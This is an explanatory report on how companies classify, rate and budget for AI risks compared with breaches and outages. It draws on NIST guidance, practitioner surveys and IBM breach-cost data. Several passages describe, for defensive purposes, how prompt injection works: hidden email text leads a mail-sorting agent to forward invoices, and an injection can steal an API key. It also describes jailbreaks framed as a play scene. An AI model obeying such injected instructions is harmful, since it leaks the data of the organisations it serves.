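# How organisations weigh AI risks against conventional security risks and budget for them

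## What is an AI risk, and how does a company normally decide what security to pay for?

In corporate security, an AI risk is a chance that artificial intelligence will cost an organisation money, customers or the ability to operate. Security departments must also still pay to guard against older threats, including data breaches, in which outsiders obtain confidential records; ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays; and outages, in which systems the business needs stop working. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders in 2026 and described a job that now includes defending traditional systems, securing AI systems, responding to attackers who use AI, and evaluating many new AI-powered security products.

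### Three kinds of AI risk

An AI failure is harm caused by an organisation's own AI system going wrong without an attacker. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has ninety days to return a coat when the policy allows thirty. The shop must either honour the promise or dispute it with her.

In an attack on AI, someone deliberately manipulates an organisation's AI system. For example, a stranger might send a firm an email containing invisible text. The AI assistant that sorts the firm's mail could treat the text as an instruction and forward a batch of invoices to the stranger.

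In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI as a tool, and the victim may have no AI systems of its own. For example, a fraudster might clone a boss's voice from a conference video, then call the company's bookkeeper and trick them into sending a payment.

The remedies have little in common. The shop needs to test its chatbot's answers against its policies, the firm with the mail assistant needs to limit what the assistant may send and to whom, and the bookkeeper needs a rule to ring back on a known number.

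The chatbot's invented returns policy is a hallucination, a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. The email trick is a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads. The model then follows them as if its user had given them. A jailbreak is input from the user that makes a model ignore its own restrictions, such as a request for forbidden material presented as a scene from a play. The mail assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or changing a database. This means it can send the invoices itself, while a model that only writes text can mislead somebody but can't act. Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval, such as the private chatbot account into which a sales manager pastes a customer list.

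Usage varies outside these definitions. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, use "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override a model's restrictions, which is close to what others call a jailbreak. They also complain that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define "AI security" and "AI safety" inconsistently. They define security as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use and interference, and safety as whether the systems behave reliably, fairly and ethically. Under these definitions, the forwarded invoices would be a security matter and the coat a safety matter. This division is awkward for a company that has a security department but no safety department.

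Official vocabularies can leave out AI failures that involve no attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a November draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a common language for attacks on AI and organises it partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Surveys add to the confusion, because an executive who names "AI risk" as a worry may mean any of the three kinds, and one who names AI as a spending priority may instead mean buying AI tools to do security work. NIST's draft guidelines from December 2025 treat securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate purposes. Barbara Cuthill, one of the drafters, expected every organisation to have to deal with all three.

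News articles described one survey result from September 2026 in ways that imply different kinds of spending. The research firm IANS and its partner Artico Search surveyed about 500 US security executives, and 69% picked AI as a use for additional security money. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, reported the choice as "AI". Lagonsin (2026), in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*, reported it as "AI for security", which suggests defensive tools. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, connected it with automating security operations and managing who has access to what, and also relayed the researchers' remark that concern about AI-enabled attacks was bringing in a flood of tools. Lagonsin and Jones both described AI as the executives' main or top priority. But Hinton (2026), in *AI Security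 Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*, pointed out that respondents could choose several priorities, so the 69% need not all have put AI first. Hinton also warned that AI-powered defence and protection of a company's own AI can address different exposures. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of these executives would pay to prevent failures in their own AI, such as a chatbot inventing a returns policy.

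BCG used separate labels for "security for AI", "AI-enabled threats" and "AI for security" when presenting its survey, which makes the answers easier to interpret.

### An ordinary risk through the year

Companies can follow an established procedure for conventional risks. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, their guidance for NIST, as a cycle of six steps: understand the organisation's circumstances, identify the risks, analyse them, rank them, respond to them, and monitor them. The steps are recommendations. Quinn and colleagues concede that many enterprises communicate security risks inconsistently and sometimes estimate them in dollars less rigorously than other risks.

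Suppose an imaginary company's travelling sales staff sometimes lose their laptops. Somebody first has to describe the risk in a form that others can analyse. Quinn and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of a poor description. A usable one runs from cause to consequence: a hurricane causes a storm surge, which floods the data centre and damages the file servers, and the business loses revenue while it cannot operate. The company enters a similar description of the laptop risk in its risk register, which lists each recognised risk with an owner, a rating and a planned response. With invented figures, the entry might look like this.

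| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | A salesperson loses an unencrypted laptop, a finder opens the customer files on it, and the company must warn the customers |
| Likelihood | High: about 12 lost laptops a year |
| Impact | Low: about $5,000 per loss on average |
| Exposure | $60,000 a year |
| Response | Mitigate: encrypt every disk |
| Cost of response | $15,000 a year |
| Owner | Head of sales operations |
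| Status | Open |

A risk rating has two parts, likelihood and impact. To judge likelihood, Quinn and colleagues recommend running experiments, reviewing the company's own past events, and researching what has happened at similar organisations. They warn against availability bias, the habit of dwelling on whatever threat one has heard about recently. The impact estimate should include secondary losses, such as customers who leave after an outage, or it will be too low. Many companies rate both parts in words (low, medium, high), but Quinn and colleagues prefer numbers where the data allow.

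The exposure in the table is the expected annual loss, which is the number of harmful events expected in a year multiplied by the average loss per event. Losing twelve laptops a year at $5,000 each gives an exposure of $60,000. Quinn and colleagues define exposure in nearly the same way, as the total loss if the event happens multiplied by the probability that it will. The two definitions give the same result for an event that can happen at most once a year. A $6 million warehouse fire with a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening each year therefore also has an exposure of $60,000. The laptop losses are small and recur every year, while the fire will probably never happen and could ruin the company if it did. The average is a starting point for ranking risks, and managers still have to consider how much the company could lose in a bad year.

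The company then chooses a response from the four options in the guidance. It can accept the risk and only monitor it, if the exposure is within what it has decided to tolerate. It can reduce ("mitigate") the risk by encrypting the disks. It can insure against the loss, although Quinn and colleagues note that an insurer cannot take over the loss of customers' trust. Or it can avoid the risk by forbidding customer files on laptops, but it should then count the sales its staff will miss without those files.

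Encryption seems the obvious choice. If it cuts the average loss to $2,000, because whoever finds a machine gets no customer data, the expected annual loss falls to $24,000. This is the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether it is tolerable too. The owner is responsible for making sure that the encryption happens and works, and for judging whether the entry still matters when the company reviews the register.

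### From the register to the budget

So far the laptops have competed with nothing. That changes when the CISO, the chief information security officer, asks for the $15,000.

Under the NIST procedure, each part of a company passes its risk register upwards, and risk officers combine the entries into one list for the whole enterprise. They have to reconcile the rating scales, since one division's "high" may be another's "moderate". The combined list also includes risks unrelated to computers. For example, a sample register from Quinn and colleagues lists a staff shortage caused by retirements, which it assigns to the human resources department, with better employee benefits among the suggested responses. Risks as different as a staff shortage and a lost laptop have no natural unit in common, so companies often translate both into money. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications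 Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), an October draft for NIST, keeps the same process of combining technology risk registers into a company-wide risk profile.

Quinn and colleagues make the chief financial officer and other officers with legal duties to the enterprise responsible for estimating how all its risks combined could affect its cash and capital. The board decides how much risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals, known as its "risk appetite", and sets ceilings on spending. Staff lower in the company report their risk estimates upward and work within the board's limits. A CISO may make a sound case for a purchase and still be turned down because the ceiling is low or another department has made a better case.

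Most of the security budget is already committed before this contest begins. Staff took 37% of the average budget in the 2026 IANS survey and software took 35%, according to Hinton. A year earlier the shares were 39% and 29%, with another 12% for outsourcing, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* described that breakdown as fairly stable over five years. Some of the software money buys new products, so the shares do not measure exactly how much a CISO can reallocate. Still, to divert much of the budget, a company has to dismiss analysts or switch off tools it relies on, and few will do so for a risk that has not yet hurt them.

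The money still open to decision is mainly the incremental budget, which is new money added to last year's budget rather than money moved from another use. There may be none, because median growth in the same survey was zero, Muncaster reported. A flat budget buys a little less each year, and Steve Martano of Artico Search warned in IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) that small increases in software renewals can quickly erode it. If a $10 million security budget includes $3.5 million for software and suppliers raise prices by 5%, the CISO must find $175,000 before buying anything new. Some organisations pay for AI projects by reallocating existing resources, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*, which means another activity loses funding and the CISO has to explain why.

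### What the procedure takes for granted

The laptops fit this process easily because the company has lost laptops before, knows who manages them, and can check whether a disk is encrypted. AI risks often lack one or more of these advantages, though some fit better than others. If a bookkeeper obeys a cloned voice and sends money to a fraudster, that is payment fraud, which is probably in the register already. The customer list in the private chatbot account is a leak of confidential data, as it would be with any other software.

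AI failures are the hardest to classify as cybersecurity risks, which Quinn and colleagues tie to the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, this means that secrets get out, data become unreliable or systems stop. The shop's chatbot disclosed no secrets and stayed online. One could call its false answer a loss of integrity, but a CISO could just as reasonably call it a customer-service problem and leave it off the security register.

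Companies also have little loss history for AI systems. A company that installed an agent in the spring has no record from earlier years, and its competitors may have little more. If the supplier replaces the underlying model in the autumn, the summer's record is for a different system. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. One respondent called traditional software attacks a "known unknown" and attacks on the organisation's own models "unknown unknowns". The respondent was describing the same estimation problem, but the interviews covered only malicious attacks and predate the spread of chatbots through ordinary business, so they are poor evidence of what companies know today.

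It can also be unclear who owns the risk. Another respondent bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. If an outside firm trained the shop's chatbot, the IT department bought it and customer service uses it, each could name one of the others as the owner. The money may also come from outside the security budget, since some companies fund AI from IT, data or innovation budgets.

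Finally, the fault may not repeat. A scan that finds an unencrypted disk will find it again each time it runs until someone fixes the disk, but a language model can answer a question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth, and a jailbreak that fails once may work later. Testers therefore run an attack many times and report its attack success rate, the share of trials in which it works. To convert that rate into an entry for the likelihood column, which is a number of harmful events per year, the company must also estimate how many people will try the attack and how often a success will do any damage.

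## Why can AI failures seem less urgent than data breaches and outages?

A risk that is awkward to enter in a risk register is easy to postpone. For their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations that used machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from examples. All 28 organisations called the security of their AI important to the business, but most of their effort was going elsewhere. One security analyst named spearphishing (fraudulent email written for a particular victim) and malware as the top threats, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only 6 of the organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

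The researchers also asked whether the organisations secured their machine-learning systems. In the paper's table, 22 answered no, 3 answered yes, and 3 government organisations gave no satisfactory answer. The introduction instead counts 25 of 28 as lacking the right tools, which matches the table only if those three lacked them too. Most of the organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and banking, where one would expect more caution than usual, so the low priority they gave AI security probably didn't come from a general lack of interest in security.

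### Later surveys and interviews

Opinion may have shifted soon afterwards. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and could not confirm that people saw these attacks as futuristic, though they noted that the surveys were two to three years apart. Their respondents still worried more about ordinary security. When asked about the most pressing security challenges in their AI work, before the researchers had mentioned any particular attack, they named attacks on machine learning 21 times and conventional problems, such as controlling who has access to what, 35 times. About half thought an attack on their own AI in the next twelve months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely or very likely.

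Two other studies from those years point to unfamiliarity. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch and colleagues, 2021) found, according to Grosse and colleagues, that people who build such systems have low awareness of security. Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people for a paper whose title begins *Security Is Not My Field, I'm a Stats Guy*. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a main obstacle was that these interviewees had little exposure to the attacks or to the tools for studying them.

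Kakkad and colleagues' own study adds less than one might expect from its date. They studied 12 professionals, recruited through a 2023 conference and a university alumni board, and 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. The two groups' results are hard to compare because the professionals filled in a ten-minute questionnaire, while the students tried two hacking puzzles. Five of the professionals said they had found security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Twelve students solved the easier puzzle, but none solved the harder one, which involved corrupting the training data of a bakery's chatbot.

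The researchers also reported that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while those with a machine learning background were not. However, the question they used to measure concern, as printed in their appendix, was whether machine learning is essential in today's computing. A person could strongly agree with that without worrying about attacks.

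*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides better recent evidence. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 25 people, including four CISOs, from 17 organisations. All worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for signs of attack. All had used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and a majority thought hallucinations could have a critical impact on their work. Over-reliance, or accepting a model's output without checking it, received the highest risk rating in almost every interview. Participants also repeatedly raised prompt injection, which was not on the researchers' list of risks.

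The participants in Thurner and colleagues' study saw AI failures as concrete problems, and their examples suggest this was because they could name the breach or outage that would result. One analyst feared that a wrong answer would leave attackers active in the network. A manager described a model that might mistakenly isolate a critical server and disrupt the business. But Thurner and colleagues recruited people with experience of language models and asked about AI in security work, so their results don't show how a CISO would rank a customer-service chatbot against ransomware.

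There is even less evidence that executives find AI risk abstract. Most of the people in these studies build models or investigate attacks, and few control a budget. The survey by Grosse and colleagues provides some indirect evidence, as respondents listed "convincing stakeholders of the risks" among their challenges. Some practitioners therefore had trouble making their case, though the stakeholders might have understood it and disagreed.

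### A week of outages

The technology failures of 11 to 17 November 2026 were obviously important. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes them for the Associated Press. On 11 November a fault at Microsoft interrupted email and other workplace tools around the world. Two days later a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, led to a nationwide halt on departing flights that lasted more than four hours, the longest in 25 years. On 16 November a software bug delayed transactions for JPMorgan Chase customers. On 17 November Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had systems out of service.

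The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused these failures or that they were linked. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI had not caused it. AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed that outage on urgent patching after researchers, with help from AI, had found flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. But the NSA said the network had gone offline during routine maintenance.

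The journalist Whittaker (2026) writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that after a big outage people first ask whether someone attacked the system, and that the answer is almost always no. Evidently, an event can seem urgent without an attacker. A grounded passenger knows something has gone wrong, an airline can count its cancelled flights, and the regulator has to explain itself the same day.

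A data breach can be much harder to see than an outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues described a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system that became public through press reports. Their source was anonymous, and it was unclear who the attackers were or what information they had taken. But investigators still had an intrusion to look for, whereas an AI system that gives a false answer may be running normally.

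### Why an AI failure is easier to miss

Companies have few records of past losses from AI, and what information they have comes mostly from tests. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 workshop of specialists from industry, universities and government. Most of what the participants knew about weaknesses in AI came from academic research, security companies, and firms testing their own systems. Such work can show that an attack is possible, but it is much less useful for estimating how often anyone tries it.

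Faults that appear only some of the time are easy to miss, so they leave even fewer failures on record. If the shop's chatbot from the earlier example gives a wrong answer to 1 in 200 questions about returns, and its errors are independent, a manager who tries 20 questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistake. The manager would need to ask about 600 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

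The harm may also come in amounts too small for anyone to report. If the chatbot handles 40,000 such questions a month, it gives 200 wrong answers. If 50 of those each cost the shop a $60 refund, the shop loses $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year. That is the same loss on the register as one four-hour website failure at $9,000 an hour. But managers will meet about the website failure that afternoon, while staff handle the refunds in dozens of ordinary customer-service calls and may never add them up.

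It can be difficult to say when an AI incident began, or whether there was one. Musser and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. For example, someone wearing sunglasses in front of a facial-recognition camera may or may not be attacking it. Two of the respondents in Grosse and colleagues' study described image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous routes, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another had seen something like a poisoning attack, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, but attributed it to a badly configured filter. A security team may need expertise in machine learning to recognise a real attack.

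A company that does find a problem with its AI system may have no reason to tell anybody. In 2023, Musser and colleagues found that organisations rarely shared information about AI weaknesses or attacks with their peers, customers or the government, and had no trusted forum for doing so. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depended on events that were already public, and mostly covered malfunctions and misuse rather than deliberate manipulation. At the time, the United States also had no general cybersecurity law that placed clear duties on most companies. A leak of customer records through an AI system could still fall under ordinary data-protection rules, but a chatbot's false statement about a returns policy usually discloses nobody's data, so the next company to install a similar chatbot doesn't learn from the mistake.

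Relying on suppliers gives companies another reason to put AI risks aside. Ten of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed bought machine learning as a service. Many security analysts also assumed that popular free toolkits from large technology companies had already been tested against attacks, as they would expect of ordinary software. Some of this attitude persists. When Thurner and colleagues asked about bias, a security engineer said "it's really not up to us" because the provider had trained the model. The customer doesn't control the training data, but it still decides which files the model can read and whether a person checks its answers.

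Unfamiliar vocabulary makes AI risks harder to explain. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they knew about machine learning, but only 29% said they knew about attacks on it. The survey included an invented attack that supposedly used training data to delete a model before anyone had trained it. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still expressed high concern.

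A plain description seems to help people see why an AI attack matters. Grosse and colleagues described each attack in two sentences without naming it. One was membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. When respondents explained why it mattered, their most common reason by far was that it would be a data breach. They connected an unfamiliar attack to a harm they already knew, much as the security staff in Thurner and colleagues' interviews did with hallucinations.

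### Availability and psychological distance

Two ideas from psychology could explain part of the difference. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard lists of men's and women's names and judged which sex appeared more often. Most chose the sex with the more famous names, although the list contained fewer of those names. A CISO who remembers the grounded flights but no chatbot incident might misjudge the two risks in the same way, through the availability bias that NIST's guidance warns risk managers about.

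Trope and Liberman (2010) argued in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* that people think more abstractly about events that seem far from their own experience. An event can seem distant because it is far away in time or place, happens to people unlike oneself, or seems unlikely to happen. The analyst's word "futuristic" suggests at least two of these kinds of distance.

Neither paper tested executives who were choosing a security budget, nor did any of the practitioner studies, so applying the theories to boardrooms is a guess. One case from the interviews suggests they may apply. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt their organisations most, poisoning came first with 10 votes. The researchers thought this might be due to the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse on Twitter within a day of its release because users had taught it to.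 A financial technology company mentioned Tay by name, so it had a memorable example in mind, but it may also have had good reason to worry because it used machine learning to recommend financial products.

The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues only partly supports the availability explanation. Respondents who had already seen someone get around their AI systems worked for organisations with more safeguards. If vivid memories explained this, those respondents might also be more worried about particular attacks, but the survey found no such relationship. The organisations may have learned that they were targets and responded sensibly. Because the survey recorded experience and safeguards at the same time, it can't show whether the safeguards reflect a bias or a reasonable response to experience.

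A 1992 study by Loch and colleagues, cited by Grosse and colleagues, weakens the case that AI failures seem less urgent because no attacker is involved. Managers who were introducing information systems ranked deliberate attacks below accidental failures. If managers still think that way, a chatbot's accidental errors should worry them more than a jailbreak does. But computing has changed a great deal since 1992, and the study did not cover AI.

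### The case that low priority was correct

A simpler explanation is that the analyst in 2020 was right. Expected annual loss depends on how many harmful events happen in a year. If criminals send a company fraudulent emails every week and nobody has ever tried to manipulate its machine-learning models, it should spend its next dollar on email security, even if a successful attack on a model would be serious.

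The 2022 survey gives this view some support. About 17% of respondents said that someone had got around their AI systems, but when the researchers asked for details, only 5 of the 139 respondents described an attack on machine learning. Those 5 include the two doubtful vehicle cases. Others described data breaches or intruders who used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Some answers were too vague to classify, so the true number could be higher.

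In a follow-up survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners which parts of their AI systems outsiders could access, then compared the answers with the assumptions in academic research. They concluded that research was often "too generous with the attacker". For example, 13 of the 16 papers on poisoning in one review assumed that an attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, but 72% of the practitioners surveyed said that outsiders had no access to their training data.

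The gap was similar for evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model produces a wrong output. Many versions of the attack require the attacker to see inside the model as well as submit inputs to it, and only 4% of practitioners reported a system that allowed both. A quarter gave outsiders no access to data, queries, the model or its outputs. Grosse and colleagues suggested that the small share of vulnerable systems might help explain why so few incidents were known. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues reported had reached a similar view of the research, much of which assumed that an attacker could change individual pixels in an image before it reached the model.

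This is a good reason to be cautious about laboratory results, but it doesn't apply to every company. All six attacks that Grosse and colleagues examined were possible against some of the systems in their survey. About a third of practitioners let outsiders submit queries and see the outputs, which is enough for some forms of evasion and for attempts to copy a model. Among practitioners who said outsiders couldn't reach their training data, 10% had taken more than three-quarters of it from public sources, where a stranger might have tampered with it earlier. Practitioners could also only report the routes of access they knew about.

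The argument also applies only to attacks. A chatbot can invent a returns policy without any attacker being involved, so evidence that attackers lack access is no reason to skip testing its answers.

### What changes when agents connect to company data

Grosse and colleagues collected their answers between April and July 2023 and left out people who only used tools such as ChatGPT. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the agents that companies have since connected to mailboxes and databases. An attacker may need only an email address to manipulate an agent that reads mail, because the agent will read whatever arrives. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or the model.

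*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language models in real use, rated prompt manipulation, either directly or through material the model reads, among the most significant risks. In one example, an attacker uses a prompt injection to steal a user's API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service. The review also found that dishonest insiders and known software flaws were critical concerns in practical deployments, so agents add to a company's older security problems.

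Agents also raise the possible cost of each incident because they can act on anything the company has given them permission to use. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper, argues that when a company's controls lag behind its AI, more capable systems can carry greater "authority exposure", and the security burden can rise faster than the productivity gains. If the company limits what a system may do regardless of its capability, better models can again justify wider use. This result is theoretical, so a company would still have to measure its own permissions and losses to know which case applies.

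Some practical experience already supports the worry. A red teamer told Thurner and colleagues that they had found a badly configured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, that gave access to all employees' salaries. The cause was an ordinary permissions mistake, and any security department would recognise the result as a leak of confidential data. Another participant, an engineer, rated the danger high for language models open to the public and lower for private ones. That distinction is useful, but a private assistant that reads outside email is also partly open to the public.

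It is less clear how soon companies should give AI risks higher priority. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) forecast in May that attackers would target companies' agents within 6 to 18 months, through their credentials, memory, tool permissions and connections to other systems. It recommends treating agents like "high-impact digital workers". But its plan for companies starts with the measures that prevent the most probable losses, and schedules control of agents, including listing them all and giving each an owner, for days 90 to 180. That timetable seems reasonable for a company whose only model sorts readings from its own factory sensors. A company whose agent already reads strangers' emails and can send invoices has less reason to wait three months to find out what the agent is allowed to do.

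## What have AI failures cost so far?

The known losses from AI failures are mostly small compared with those from data breaches and outages, and nobody has a reliable total for them. Part of the difference comes from record-keeping, since many breached companies must legally notify the authorities, and researchers have been asking such companies about their costs since 2005. The evidence on AI failures consists of court rulings, news stories, complaints from people whose data disappeared, and surveys that use different definitions of failure.

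### The price of a data breach

The most quoted figure comes from an annual study that IBM sponsors and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than a year earlier. The researchers studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. They held 3,558 interviews, according to *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the results by the trade publication ComplexDiscovery.

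For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), interviewers ask people at each organisation about the cost of four activities: detecting and investigating the breach, notifying the people affected, helping victims and dealing with regulators afterwards, and coping with lost business. Respondents mark a point on a number line for each category instead of giving an exact sum, which protects confidentiality and persuades more of them to answer. They estimate indirect costs separately.

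Suppose a hotel chain loses 40,000 guests' records. It has invoices for $900,000 of investigation, $200,000 of letters and phone calls, and $1.1 million of legal fees, fines and credit monitoring. Its marketing director guesses that lost customers will cost another $1.5 million. The study records the breach as costing $3.7 million, 40% of which is the marketing director's guess. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that detection and lost business together made up 63% of costs in the 2026 results.

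All 602 organisations had suffered a breach, so the average cost can help a company estimate the impact of a breach for its risk register, but not the likelihood. A company that expects such a breach once in fifty years has an expected annual loss of about $100,000, rising to about $1 million if it expects one every five years.

The researchers also leave out very small and very large breaches. Those in the 2026 study ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). One official listing put the number of users affected by the April 2026 attack on Canvas, a learning platform for schools, at 275 million, so that attack couldn't have raised the average cost, though a few expensive breaches within the range could have. IBM warns readers not to multiply its cost per record to estimate the cost of a breach of millions of records, so the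 study is little help to a board trying to estimate its worst-case loss.

Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement, not at random, so a margin of error can't be calculated for the figures. The researchers think their sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and they didn't test whether those that declined to take part had different costs. They also recruit different organisations each year, so some of the 12% rise may reflect the change of companies.

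IBM also has a commercial interest in the results because, as ComplexDiscovery pointed out, it sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour. Breaches cost organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security an average of $4 million each, against $5.93 million for those that used none. IBM calls the difference a saving, but the study doesn't control for how well the security department is run, and a well-run one might both buy such tools and contain breaches quickly for other reasons.

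### Where AI appears in the breach figures

IBM's 2026 results include separate figures for attacks that used AI, attacks on the victim's own AI, and shadow AI. The costs below come from ComplexDiscovery's reading of those results, and the two 27% shares come from IBM's announcement.

| Type of breach or incident | How common | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| All breaches in the study | 602 organisations | $4.99 million |
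| Malicious attack, attacker used AI | About a quarter of malicious attacks | $6.04 million |
| Malicious attack, no AI used | Most other malicious attacks | $5.03 million |
| Attack on AI: model inversion | Not stated | $6.07 million |
| Attack on AI: prompt injection | Not stated | $5.89 million |
| Attack on AI: cloud misconfiguration | 27% of AI incidents | $5.25 million |
| Attack on AI: connected applications, APIs or plug-ins | 27% of AI incidents | $4.37 million |
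| Shadow AI involved | 43% of organisations | $5.39 million |

IBM (2026) reported that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled and that these cost $6 million on average. Most of them involved deepfake impersonation or malicious software. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that malicious attacks made up 55% of all the breaches, while human error and IT failures caused the rest. A quarter of 55% is about 14%, so roughly one breach in seven was AI-enabled. Security Management mistakenly reported $6 million as the average cost of all breaches.

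It isn't clear that the attackers' use of AI caused the extra $1 million. Of these attacks, 62% hit critical infrastructure, most often in financial services and energy. Breaches in financial services averaged about $6.3 million whether or not anyone used AI. Attackers may be using AI more often against organisations whose breaches are expensive anyway, in which case some of the difference would remain without AI. Another 11% of the organisations that suffered a malicious attack couldn't tell whether the attackers had used AI.

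Separately, about 21% of the organisations reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% the year before. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes these as incidents that compromise AI systems, training data or infrastructure. The most common causes were in the surrounding systems, where attackers got in through connected applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data and commands), or through badly configured cloud services.

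The most expensive incidents involved the models more directly. In model inversion, an attacker questions a model repeatedly and reconstructs confidential training data from its answers. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM's researchers as arguing that such attacks extend the clean-up "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance". That is plausible, but the average costs are based on few cases. If 21% of 602 organisations had an AI incident, that is about 126 organisations. The most common causes each accounted for 27% of these, or about 34, so the average for prompt injection probably comes from fewer than 34. Two or three expensive cases could change it considerably.

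*AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, gives an average cost of $5.33 million for breaches that involved the victim's AI and $4.70 million for those that did not. These figures also don't quite match the overall average of $4.99 million. If 21% of breaches involved the victim's AI and the rest did not, the overall average would be about $4.83 million. Perhaps some victims didn't know whether their AI was involved, and had higher costs.

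Kiteworks also argues that the industry worries too much about hallucinations, bias and jailbreaks, because the breach data point to unsecured APIs and cloud services. Securing those systems is sound advice, but a study of data breaches can't show that hallucinations cost little, because it excludes false answers that disclose no records.

Shadow AI can lead to an accident, such as a leaked customer list, or an attack. ComplexDiscovery reports that incidents involving shadow AI affected 43% of the organisations studied, up from 20% a year earlier, and that the average cost rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. *Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026) instead treats the 43% as a share of security incidents, which is a different measure because one organisation can have many incidents.

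Of the shadow AI incidents, 49% led to data loss or compromise, 42% disrupted operations and 21% led to a regulatory fine. Some had more than one of these effects, and the category evidently covers more than data leaks. Part of the increase may come from better detection, since an organisation that starts looking for unapproved tools will find more of them. Adding the 43% to the 21% for attacks on AI could count the same organisation twice.

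The study has no separate category for AI failures. If an AI agent emailed a customer file to the wrong address, the breach might appear under human error or IT failure, with nothing to indicate that an AI system had caused it.

### What individual failures cost

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, over a mistake by its chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected that argument.

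*AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, says the airline also faced legal fees, bad press and lost goodwill, but puts no sum on them. The number of other passengers who received the same answer matters more for an airline. Most people won't go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so the cost of a repeated error may fall mainly on customers who never complain.

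Hallucinations have cost consultancies more. In 2025 Deloitte partially refunded the Australian government for a report on welfare policy. AI4SP's *AI Hallucinations* (2025) lists invented court judgments and twenty fabricated academic references among the report's faults. The newsletter gives a figure of nearly $300,000, but this appears to be the approximate value of the whole A$440,000 contract, and Deloitte returned only part of that.

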